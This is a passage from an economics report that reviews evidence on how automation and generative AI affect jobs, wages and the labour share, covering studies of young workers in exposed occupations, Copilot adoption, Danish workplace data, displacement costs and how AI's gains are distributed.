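This is an unusually large share for a single cause, and there are several reasons to doubt it. An industry's labour share can fall because of monopoly profits, imports or weaker unions, as well as machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested these alternatives and found that they changed the result little, but bargaining power is hard to measure. If employers gained bargaining power over factory workers for reasons unrelated to technology, those workers' wages and their industry's labour share would fall together, as they would under automation.

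Other economists put more weight on policy. Congress left the federal minimum wage at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990 while prices rose by nearly half, and the gap between low-paid and middle-paid workers widened rapidly over the same period. Automation and the minimum wage's decline in real terms may both have contributed. Their estimated shares need not add up to 100 percent, because a worker displaced from a factory loses more when the minimum wage in her next job is lower.

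The estimate also leaves out inequality within groups, which accounts for a good deal of American inequality. For example, it doesn't count the gap between two white, American-born men of the same age and education who earn $20 and $60 an hour.

Bargaining and automation may be compatible explanations. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue that firms tend to automate jobs in which workers earn a rent, meaning more than they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a machine operator earns $35 an hour and could get $22 in another job. Her employer saves more by replacing her than by replacing someone who earns $22 for equally difficult work. If she is replaced, she loses the $13 premium, and competition from other displaced workers may push her new wage below $22.

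### Jobs that did not exist in 1940

The best evidence for the reinstatement effect comes from census records. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of the job titles people write on their forms and updates it every decade. In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller searched successive editions for new titles, such as wind turbine technician. They estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that had appeared since 1940.

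So automation did not use up a fixed stock of work. But the change was gradual. Older kinds of work fell from all employment to 40 percent of it over 78 years, an average decline in their share of about 1.2 percent a year. Some new job titles may describe old tasks that have become specialised, and the census can't show whether the people whose tasks disappeared got the new jobs.

Displaced workers' chances of moving into new kinds of work have probably got worse. Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs, which a displaced machine operator or typist might have been able to do. Since then, it has been mostly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. Autor and his co-authors also used patents to separate inventions that replace workers from those that make workers more useful. They found that the first kind reduced demand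 for labour more strongly after 1980, while the second kind raised it no more than before.

### The Engels' pause

The British industrial revolution is the usual example of how long workers can wait for a share of the gains. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in 1845, about when the wage stagnation was ending.

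Allen argues that the new factories, machines and cities needed more capital than Britain had. This scarcity let the owners of capital take most of the gains, and because they also did most of the saving, their profits paid for further investment. By the middle of the century there was enough capital for the new technology, and wages began to rise with output. Other historians give more credit to inventions such as the railway, which created many new kinds of work, or to unions and political reform. Cheaper food after the repeal of the Corn Laws also helped. These changes came close together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

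Historians also disagree about the wage figures. Charles Feinstein calculated in 1998 that working-class living standards improved by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson had earlier estimated that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850, and Gregory Clark's later series is also more optimistic than Feinstein's. The estimates depend heavily on which trades the historian includes and how much weight bread, rent and clothing get in the cost of living. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf (2019) questioned the usual method of estimating yearly income from daily pay, because it requires a guess at the number of days worked. They used the pay of men on annual contracts instead and concluded that historians had underestimated the industrial working year. If so, families had more money than the pessimists thought, but they worked more days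 to earn it.

Even if Allen's numbers are right, population growth and war held wages down along with machines. England's population more than doubled over the period, and Britain spent over twenty years at war with France. The handloom weavers are a clearer case of displacement. Power looms destroyed their trade, and many were dead or too old to benefit by the time wages in general were rising.

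### Where AI may differ

Robots spread slowly. The United States went from about 0.4 robots per thousand workers in the early 1990s to 1.4 in the late 2000s. Each one cost tens of thousands of dollars, and paying specialists to install and program it made up about two-thirds of the total cost. A company can give every employee access to an AI model through the computers they already have. If firms then reorganise their work just as quickly, they can't rely on retirements and reduced hiring to shrink an occupation, and new kinds of work would have to appear much faster than they have since 1940. Speed could also help workers if it brings the later wage gains forward. In Allen's account, the pause in British wage growth lasted as long as it did because capital accumulated slowly.

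Robots mostly took over manual tasks, and many people could avoid competing with them by taking office jobs, as young Germans did when they chose university over factory apprenticeships. AI can do some of those graduates' work, so more education may not offer the same protection. But much of the harm from earlier automation fell on people without degrees, and AI that competes with lawyers and programmers could narrow the pay gap between them and everyone else.

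About 38 percent of industrial robots were in the car industry, so most employers could still hire the workers it displaced. AI can spread through banking, law, advertising and customer service at once, and a displaced bank clerk may find that insurers are cutting the same job. AI could also lower prices in all of these industries, which would leave households with more to spend on other things than cheaper cars alone did.

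This breadth also makes the effects of AI harder to measure. Acemoglu and Restrepo could compare Detroit with places that had few factories, but almost every town has offices where people might use AI. If AI affects all towns at the same time, comparing them will show little difference, however large the total effect is.

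## What generative AI has done to jobs and wages so far

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or images on request. Most people first came across it when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so researchers usually measure changes in employment from that month. Some compare occupations with high and low AI exposure, whereas economists studying robots compared towns. An occupation's exposure is a score of how many of its tasks AI could do or how much people already use AI for them. Other researchers compare firms that use AI with firms that don't.

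National figures for the United States show no obvious damage from AI. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in September 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers*, 2026). New claims for unemployment benefits had been below 200,000 a week for two weeks running, which Berger took as a sign of very few layoffs (*High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, 2026). SIEPR found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. In October 2026, the Budget Lab at Yale University found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026).

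Unemployment figures and benefit claims would probably miss a small effect from AI. Both rise and fall with the seasons, natural disasters and the state of the economy, and Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that this makes a change spread thinly over many workplaces hard to pick out. Benefit claims also leave out most people who have never had a job, because they usually can't claim.

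### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence of harm comes from the payroll company ADP, whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's anonymous records to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. They scored each occupation's exposure to AI in two main ways. One score uses ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4 of how easily language models could automate each task in the occupation. The other uses Anthropic's records of what people ask its Claude models to do. They sorted occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed.

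Across all ages, there was no widespread loss of jobs at the firms studied. Employment rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the group of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups, while it grew by about 10 percent in the other three.

If both sets of occupations had started with 1,000 young workers, the exposed ones would now have 890 and the less exposed ones 1,100. The difference of 210 is 19 percent of 1,100, which is the gap that newspapers often quote. Nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of young workers lost their jobs. By the same measure, the gap has widened from 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap.

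Employers shrank these jobs mostly by hiring fewer people. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in exposed occupations as in others, while hiring has diverged between the two groups. A wave of dismissals would have raised the rate of departures from exposed occupations.

The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Anthropic's data separate uses that replace human work, such as telling Claude to write a press release, from uses that complement it, such as asking Claude what is wrong with a draft they wrote themselves. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less in occupations where the share of automating use was one standard deviation higher. Complementary use had no clear relation to their employment, and among workers in their forties it was associated with slightly faster growth. This is roughly what the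 task model predicts. However, the evidence is limited because Claude itself classifies the uses and the records cover only one company's products.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is best at knowledge that people have written down, such as accounting rules or programming syntax, and that this knowledge is also most of what a new graduate has to offer. A senior accountant also knows things that no textbook covers, such as which clients tend to forget an invoice. In occupations that rely more on such experience, employment of older workers has grown faster. But the researchers' measure of written knowledge is based partly on how much education a job requires, and its link with young workers' employment is no longer statistically significant once they account for the share of graduates in each occupation.

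### How much of the gap comes from AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured what AI caused. When they compared only the occupations most and least exposed to AI, young workers' employment grew by 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group. But more exposed occupations also employ many more graduates. In the least exposed group, at most 35 percent of workers in any occupation have a degree. When they adjusted for the share of graduates, the difference fell to 9 points.

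Whether 9 or 18 is the better estimate depends on why young graduates have done worse, which the payroll data can't show. If school and university closures during the pandemic left them less prepared for work, 9 is closer to the truth. If AI does the kind of work that degrees prepare people for, 18 is closer, because the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

The exposed occupations had also been losing ground since before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home, young workers' employment in these occupations rose about 13 points relative to other occupations. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, and this reversal was mostly complete by November 2022. The decline then continued for more than three years, which is hard to explain as a return to normal.

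Rising interest rates are another possible cause. The US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and SIEPR cites two papers that find hiring in exposed occupations started to fall between those dates. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* also describes a decline in job postings for these occupations that began in 2022. The AI models of that year were too limited to have replaced many people. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left it almost unchanged. That adjustment is not conclusive, because it relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly in industries that make goods. Software companies that had expanded while borrowing was cheap may have reacted differently in 2022. SIEPR also notes that in an earlier version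 of the study with extra controls, the fall among young workers was not notable until 2024, when AI was a more plausible cause.

The gap between the most and least exposed groups of young workers is also much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024, it was about 2 percentage points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and could have been zero, compared with 13 points in ADP's records. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, and differ mainly in education, health care and public administration. Some of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Still, ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so the 19 percent figure is a better guide to large offices than to the average American employer.

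Unemployment among new graduates was 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to SIEPR. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied the summer when the class of 2026 entered the job market. From June to August, recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates, or with young people without degrees. Ιncluding people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the rate nearly two points higher, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either. These results don't rule out the gap in ADP's records, because graduates who settle for other jobs don't count as unemployed.

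### Inside the firms that adopt AI

It seems more direct to compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. SIEPR describes a study in which employment at firms that bought AI grew by 10 percent over the next two years. But as with robots, AI may not have caused all of that growth, because expanding firms are more likely to adopt it.

Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum used American résumés and job advertisements to compare firms that adopted generative AI with other firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for staff to bring generative AI into the business. Junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, mainly because adopters hired fewer junior workers. But many companies that use AI never advertise for such staff, and those that do may differ from the rest in other ways.

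Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found a way around this problem. They studied 5,414 multinational companies that already kept their code on GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, Dillon's employer. In January 2023, GitHub started selling these companies an AI coding assistant called Copilot. At a large company, lawyers, security staff and buyers have to approve such a tool, and it is easiest to get them together when the GitHub contract is due for review. The companies had fixed their review dates before Copilot existed, so those with early dates were more likely to get Copilot early, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

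A year after its review, a company was 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than one still waiting, and it was hiring 7.6 percent fewer technical workers. Most companies would have made the same choice whenever their review took place, so the effect on those that adopted Copilot because of the review must be several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that these companies hired 29 percent fewer technical workers a quarter. The method would fail if reviews reduced hiring in some other way, such as through budget cuts made at the same time. That seems unlikely, because reviews before the launch did not affect technical hiring, and reviews after it did not affect the hiring of accountants.

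The companies mostly hired fewer beginners for jobs that consist largely of coding, and did not dismiss more people. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. New recruits to senior posts had about 1.3 more years of experience than before and more often had a postgraduate degree. Experiments usually find that AI helps beginners most. In one call centre, according to SIEPR, an AI assistant raised the number of problems that novice and less skilled staff solved per hour by 30 percent and had no effect on the most skilled. Raymond and Dillon's result means that a company can want fewer junior programmers even when a tool makes them much faster.

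In Raymond and Dillon's data, monthly hiring at companies that never adopted Copilot also fell, from 2.7 percent of staff in January 2022 to 1.8 percent in December 2024. They estimate that such general declines account for at least half of the drop in technical hiring since 2022. A study that compares only exposed and unexposed occupations may attribute much of this decline to AI.

*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses much broader data, covering 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. It studies the foreign branches of companies that adopt AI, since a head office is unlikely to base that decision on how business is going at one distant branch. The junior share of staff fell at these branches compared with similar branches of other companies. This resembles the American result, but most of the fall came from growth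 in senior employment. For example, if an office with 40 junior and 60 senior staff adds ten seniors, its junior share drops from 40 to 36 percent with no loss of junior staff. Total employment may even have grown a little. Chandar also worked on the ADP study, so the two results probably differ more because of data and method than because of the researchers' outlook.

Denmark has the best records for following both workers and firms. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists, office clerks and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. Using difference-in-differences, they compared workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots with those that didn't, before and after ChatGPT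 arrived. They found no effect on total hours and could rule out any change larger than 2 percent.

Young workers' jobs declined in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged AI. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate how much of this decline AI adoption could explain at most. The largest effect within their margin of error is a fall of a third of a percentage point in the early-career share of staff at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. About 43 percent of workplaces did so, which means adoption could have lowered the overall share by at most about 0.14 points. The share fell by about 0.6 points, so adoption explains less than a quarter of the decline, and possibly none of it.

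Work did change inside these workplaces. Most people who saved time with a chatbot spent it on other tasks in their job. About 17 percent of users at workplaces with an AI programme had new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written. These new tasks are a small example of the reinstatement effect, though nobody knows how long people will remain better than AI at this kind of checking.

### Little change in pay so far

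Most studies have found little sign that employers who need fewer people are also paying less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay followed almost the same trend in exposed and unexposed occupations. But average pay rises when a firm stops hiring beginners, even if nobody gets a raise, so they also looked at people who stayed with the same employer. After inflation, these people's pay grew more slowly in more exposed jobs, and not only among the young. Starting pay for young recruits had no clear relation to exposure, while for older recruits it rose a little faster in exposed jobs. These differences were all small compared with the gap in employment.

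Base pay leaves out bonuses, company shares and overtime, which can be a large part of income in exposed occupations, so employers could be spending less on these without it showing in base pay. Employers are also generally slow to cut wages. Another possibility, which follows from Autor and Thompson's work, is that AI is removing easy tasks from some jobs and expert tasks from others, with opposite effects on pay.

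The Danish records, which include all earnings, show a similar pattern. Chatbot users earned 4 to 9 percent more than comparable people who didn't use chatbots, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Since then their earnings have not changed by more than 2 percent relative to non-users, even among people who said that AI saved them over an hour a day. When Humlum and Vestergaard asked users, 97.7 percent said that chatbots had made no difference to their earnings. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for users who moved to a new occupation than for other workers, but there were too few of these users to affect the average, and people often change occupation because somebody has offered them more money.

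The largest reported wage loss comes from the investment firm Apollo Global Management. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025, using Anthropic's data on what people do with Claude. They report a "6.7% decline in real wage growth" in highly exposed occupations after 2023, and no effect on employment. They seem to mean that pay ended up 6.7 percent lower than it would have been, which is a much bigger loss than a slight slowdown in annual raises. They put the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which would be 6.7 percent of a $72,000 salary.

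The details make the estimate harder to believe. Edlich and Slok find a 24.3 percent decline for service workers, a 10.7 percent decline for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, and no significant change for top earners. A loss of 24 percent in about two years would be extraordinary for any group, and AI has so far competed mainly with office workers. The labour shortages after the pandemic could also explain part of the pattern. Cooks, warehouse staff and others whose work AI can barely do got unusually large raises during the shortages, so low-paid clerks would have fallen behind them even without AI.

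The academics José Azar, Mireia Gine and Javier Sanz-Espín do agree with Apollo about the direction of the effect in their 2025 paper, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages*. They too rely on differences in exposure between occupations, so they have the same difficulty separating AI from everything else that happened to those occupations after the pandemic.

### The missing white-collar jobs

Some researchers compare employment across the economy with what past trends would predict. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies job-market data, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, projected the 2005–2019 growth in white-collar employment forward to the present. On that trend, the United States would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. It has about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar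 employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

The fall of 700,000 is a count of actual jobs, and it is striking because the economy was growing. The figure of 1.5 million is much less certain, because more than half of it consists of jobs that would have existed only if growth had continued as before. The researchers name the end of heavy pandemic hiring and more expensive borrowing as possible causes alongside AI. They also found that in industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while the share in the economy as a whole barely changed. That decline is consistent with the evidence on young workers, but it is much smaller than the gap in ADP's records.

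### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

The number of layoffs that companies attribute to AI gets more attention than any of these studies, but it is probably the least reliable figure. The best-known American count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. Every month it adds up the job cuts employers have announced and sorts them by the reasons given. SIEPR cites a June 2026 headline that AI had become the leading reason. But when Berger looked at benefit claims that September, he found that layoffs were even lower than in the first half of the year.

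Companies choose how to explain their layoffs, and AI is an attractive explanation. Chief executives sound forward-looking when they say that software now does the work, but careless when they admit to having hired too many people in 2021. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has accused technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs, though OpenAI also benefits if people don't blame AI for them. Even an honest company may mean different things when it attributes layoffs to AI. It may have dismissed 500 people because an AI system now answers their calls, in which case AI has displaced them, or to pay for data centres, in which case nobody has automated their work. SIEPR thinks some recent layoffs are of the second kind.

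An announcement is also only a plan, which a company may carry out partly by leaving posts empty, or not carry out at all, so a count of announced layoffs can include some that never happen. The count also misses most layoffs at small employers, which rarely announce them, and, most importantly, it can't include the junior programmers whom Raymond and Dillon's companies never hired.

Surveys and official records show less dramatic effects. SIEPR reports that only 5 percent of firms in a Census Bureau survey said AI had affected their employment, and as many reported gains as losses. AI has surely caused some of the layoffs attributed to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in occupations exposed to AI.

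### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each group of researchers measured.

| Study | Comparison | Data end | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workplaces that do and don't encourage chatbots | December 2024 | No change in total hours above 2 percent |
| Raymond and Dillon | Companies with early and late contract reviews | June 2025 | 29 percent fewer technical hires a quarter |
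| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young workers in more and less exposed occupations | June 2026 | 19 percent employment gap |
| Fairlie and Wu | Recent graduates and other workers | August 2026 | No significant rise in unemployment |

A large fall in hiring can have little effect on headcount. Before Copilot, the average company in Raymond and Dillon's study hired about 55 technical workers a quarter, and a 29 percent cut reduces that to 39. Those 16 fewer hires equal 0.2 percent of a workforce of 8,000. Even after a full year the loss would be under 1 percent, too small for the Danish study to have ruled out. Raymond and Dillon found no change in the total number of technical staff in the first year. If companies keep hiring at the lower rate, the effect will grow, and headcount studies will detect it later.

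Studies that compare occupations by their exposure to AI can blame it for job losses caused by high interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Studies that compare AI users with non-users can miss harm that AI does to both groups. For example, a firm that has not yet bought any AI may stop hiring junior analysts because it expects AI to do their work next year. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) treats this as a central problem and tracks expected and actual use separately. Humlum and Vestergaard accept that such expectations would push their estimates towards zero. Such expectations or a weak economy could explain why young Danes fell behind at workplaces with and without chatbots.

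Job postings are hard to interpret because they change so quickly. Revelio Labs put the gap in postings between the occupations most and least exposed to AI at 40 percent in July 2026 and 29 percent in September. The threat from AI can't have fallen that much in two months, so a study whose data end at a high or low point can easily make AI's effect look larger or smaller than it is.

The technology also changed during the studies. The Danish data end in December 2024, eight months before OpenAI released GPT-5. At that time, most people used AI to draft text and answer questions. Raymond and Dillon studied a tool that mainly suggested code and answered programmers' questions. Companies now have AI agents that can work through a long task alone, and only the last months of ADP's records cover them. A finding of no effect in December 2024 is therefore weak evidence about these agents, although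 it is good evidence about the chatbots of 2024.

### What the evidence adds up to

By the middle of 2026, generative AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States, and any effect on total employment was small. It could still have harmed young people, who make up less than a tenth of the workers in ADP's sample. A little over half of these young workers were in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. Even if AI caused the entire 19 percent gap, the missing jobs would be about 1 percent of employment at these firms. A loss of that size could easily go unnoticed in national statistics, but it would matter a great deal to people looking for their first job.

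The evidence that AI caused at least some of this loss is strongest for junior programmers at large companies, because the timing of the GitHub contracts was a matter of chance. For other occupations, the evidence is that the patterns fit AI better than rival explanations, particularly the larger losses where people use AI to replace work. None of these studies can show whether the people who missed out on a first job found something as good elsewhere. Raymond and Dillon point out that smaller employers may have hired some of the programmers the large companies turned away.

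## Who bears the losses and who receives the gains

AI is too new for anyone to know how the people it displaces will be doing in twenty years. The best guide is earlier mass layoffs. Economists have followed some of the laid-off workers for two decades, and many never caught up with similar people who kept their jobs.

### What losing a job costs

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) combined 13 years of earnings records for 5 percent of Pennsylvania's workforce with information about employers. It studied people who had spent at least six years at a firm and left it between 1980 and 1986, after its workforce had shrunk by more than 30 percent. Cuts that large probably include more than a firm's worst performers, so the workers' later earnings mostly reflect the layoff.

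Six years after losing their jobs, these workers earned an estimated 25 percent less than if they had kept them, based on the earnings of similar workers who did. The gap had barely narrowed since the third year. Manufacturing workers who found another job in the same narrow industry still earned about 20 percent less, and those who left manufacturing earned 38 percent less. In Connecticut, which had a stronger economy, the loss after six years was as much as 15 percent, according to Couch and Placzek (2010) in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited*.

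In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used national Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to study men aged 50 or younger who had been in their jobs for at least three years. In the first year after a mass layoff, these men lost 25 percent of their former earnings if the economy was growing and 39 percent if it was in recession. Ten to twenty years later, the loss was still about 10 percent for men laid off during growth and 15 to 20 percent for those laid off in a recession.

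| US unemployment in the year of the layoff | Years of former pay lost | Loss for someone who earned $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 | $53,000 |
| 5% to 5.9% | 1.56 | $78,000 |
| 6% to 6.9% | 1.58 | $79,000 |
| 7% to 7.9% | 2.07 | $104,000 |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | $141,000 |

Laid-off women lost an average of 1.5 years' pay, compared with 1.7 for men. Layoffs can also shorten lives. Davis and von Wachter cite research on Pennsylvania men whose death rate as much as doubled soon after they were laid off, though they consider the state's deep recession a very bad case.

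These figures describe long-serving workers at firms that made mass layoffs, and most job losses cost workers less. The comparison group also includes only people who stayed with their employer for the next few years. Adding people who quit or lost their jobs in smaller layoffs to that group reduces the estimated loss by about a quarter. The figures also don't measure losses among people who were never hired, who seem to account for most of AI's effect on young workers so far.

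Losing a job to technology may be worse than losing it for other reasons. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*, describes a Goldman Sachs study of more than 20,000 Americans. Over ten years, the real earnings of people who lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Many of the workers displaced by technology took more routine jobs because it had made their skills less valuable elsewhere too.

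The Goldman economists found that younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as others, and they doubt that AI will hit new graduates especially hard. Davis and von Wachter's results suggest that being young helps mainly when other employers are hiring. In good times, displaced men in their twenties lost about 8 percent of their expected future earnings and men in their forties lost 15 percent, but in recessions both groups lost about 22 percent.

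### Who could move to another job

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) rates 356 occupations on how well their workers could cope with losing their jobs. The rating gives equal weight to savings, the fit between workers' skills and other jobs, the density of local employment, and the share of workers aged 55 or over. Of the 37.1 million people in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above the median for ability to cope.

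Another 6.1 million workers, 86 percent of them women, are in the lowest-scoring quarter, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). They include 2.5 million general office clerks and 1.7 million secretaries. Their share of local employment is highest in college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many clerks.

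The first result is less reassuring than it sounds, because exposed workers score well mainly due to their higher savings. Exposure is much more weakly linked to transferable skills. Savings help a family pay its bills during a long job search, but most of the studies that Manning and Aguirre review find that savings do little to raise the worker's next wage.

Web developers and software testers are near the top of the ranking, but AI may also learn to do many of the other jobs that suit their skills. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) makes the same point about exposed occupations in general. Their skills overlap with those of many other jobs, so workers have more alternatives, but cuts could eliminate several of them at once.

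### How the gains reach people

When a firm replaces staff with cheaper software, the savings at first go to its owners as profit. American companies' after-tax profits rose from 5.8 percent of GDP in 2000 to 12.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026, as the economist Dean Baker (2026) reports in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*. The comparison somewhat overstates the rise, because profits were unusually low in 2000 and Congress has since cut the corporate tax rate. AI explains only part of the rise. Since 2019, profits have risen by 270 percent in the information industry but by 590 percent in fossil fuels.

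Few households own enough shares to benefit much. In 2025, the richest 1 percent of American households held about half of all household-owned shares and share funds, according to the Federal Reserve. The richest tenth held nearly 90 percent and the poorer half about 1 percent. Much of the gain also goes abroad. Steven Rosenthal and Theo Burke of the Tax Policy Center estimated that foreigners owned about 40 percent of US corporate stock in 2019, counting stock in foreign companies' American subsidiaries.

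Some of the gains go to workers whose skills AI makes more valuable. Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers more than $100 million each in 2025, and data centres need electricians. But using AI at work does not necessarily raise a worker's pay. In Danish records, chatbots had not noticeably raised their users' earnings by the end of 2024.

Consumers gain when prices fall, but how much they gain depends on what they buy. Software and translation are getting cheaper, but housing takes about a third of the average American household's spending, and AI can't add land to a crowded city. Price statistics don't capture the value of free or very cheap tools. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. From the answers, they estimated that it was worth $97 billion to US users in 2024, many times what those users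 paid for it.

Pensions spread the profits more widely than the Federal Reserve's ownership figures show, because those figures leave out shares held in most workplace pension plans. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, 54 percent of families had a retirement account, with a median balance of $87,000. If a family with that balance holds 60 percent of it in shares and AI raises share prices by 20 percent, the family gains about $10,000. That is less than a seventh of what a worker earning $50,000 loses in a mass layoff when unemployment is between 5 and 6 percent. Retired people with a fixed pension gain nothing directly, because a rise in the fund's shares benefits the employer that has to pay the pension.

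### Why the labour share is hard to measure

The official US labour share, which covers businesses outside farming, was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), in the International Business Times, gives 49.6 percent for the third quarter. This figure is employees' pay and benefits divided by the income of the whole economy, including the rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves. By this measure, 2026 is likely to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of the economy's income.

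The labour share is hard to measure partly because it isn't always clear what counts as pay. A self-employed plumber who makes $80,000 a year earns some of it by working and some from owning a van and tools. The official measure assumes that the self-employed earn as much per hour as employees, while the 49.6 percent figure counts none of their income as pay. The bureau also publishes a labour share for employees of nonfinancial corporations, which avoids this assumption but leaves out many small businesses. Lawyers and doctors who own their practices can often choose whether to take their income as salary or profit, and tax rules influence that choice.

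Heavy spending on short-lived AI chips could also lower the published labour share without making shareholders any richer. Suppose a company has an income of $100 million, pays its staff $50 million and loses $10 million a year in the value of its equipment. It then buys AI chips, which raise its income to $110 million and the yearly loss in value to $20 million. The labour share falls from 50 percent to about 45 percent, even though the owners keep $40 million in both cases. If the loss in value is first subtracted from income, the labour share is 56 percent both before and after the purchase.

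The average worker did not gain from growth in the year to mid-2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) found that hourly pay and benefits fell by 0.1 percent after inflation.

### The case that competition spreads the gains

The strongest evidence that gains spread without new taxes comes from the economist William Nordhaus. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), he estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, counting only profit above the normal return. By his estimate, innovators initially keep about 7 percent of the benefit, and their share shrinks by roughly a fifth each year as others copy them. If an invention saves the economy $100 million a year, the inventor keeps $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and less than $1 million by the eleventh. Nearly all the rest goes to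 buyers through lower prices.

AI prices have followed this pattern so far. Stanford University's *AI Index* (2025) found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens in under two years. Several companies sell similar models, and others give theirs away. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025 but spent far more, so investors were in effect subsidising its customers.

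Some parts of the industry are less competitive. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips for training AI models, made a profit of $73 billion on sales of $130 billion in the year to January 2025. The firms that use AI may also keep part of the saving. If the cost of handling an insurance policy drops by $40, competing insurers eventually cut the price by about $40, whereas a monopolist would cut it by $20 in the simplest textbook case.

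American firms may have gained market power since Nordhaus's data ended. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in 2020 that the average markup over production cost rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. Critics reply that the rise is much smaller if the calculation counts marketing and administration as costs, and that some industries are concentrated because the best firms won customers with lower prices.

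Share prices offer a rough test of whether Nordhaus's figure will hold for AI. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion in November 2026, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. To give shareholders 8 percent a year on that sum, the company would have to earn about $140 billion a year. If that were only 2.2 percent of the value its models create, that value would exceed $6 trillion a year, nearly a fifth of US output. Some of the $140 billion would be a normal return, and some of the value would arise abroad. Still, unless the shares are badly overpriced, investors seem to expect either that everyone else will benefit enormously or that the company will keep much more than 2.2 percent.

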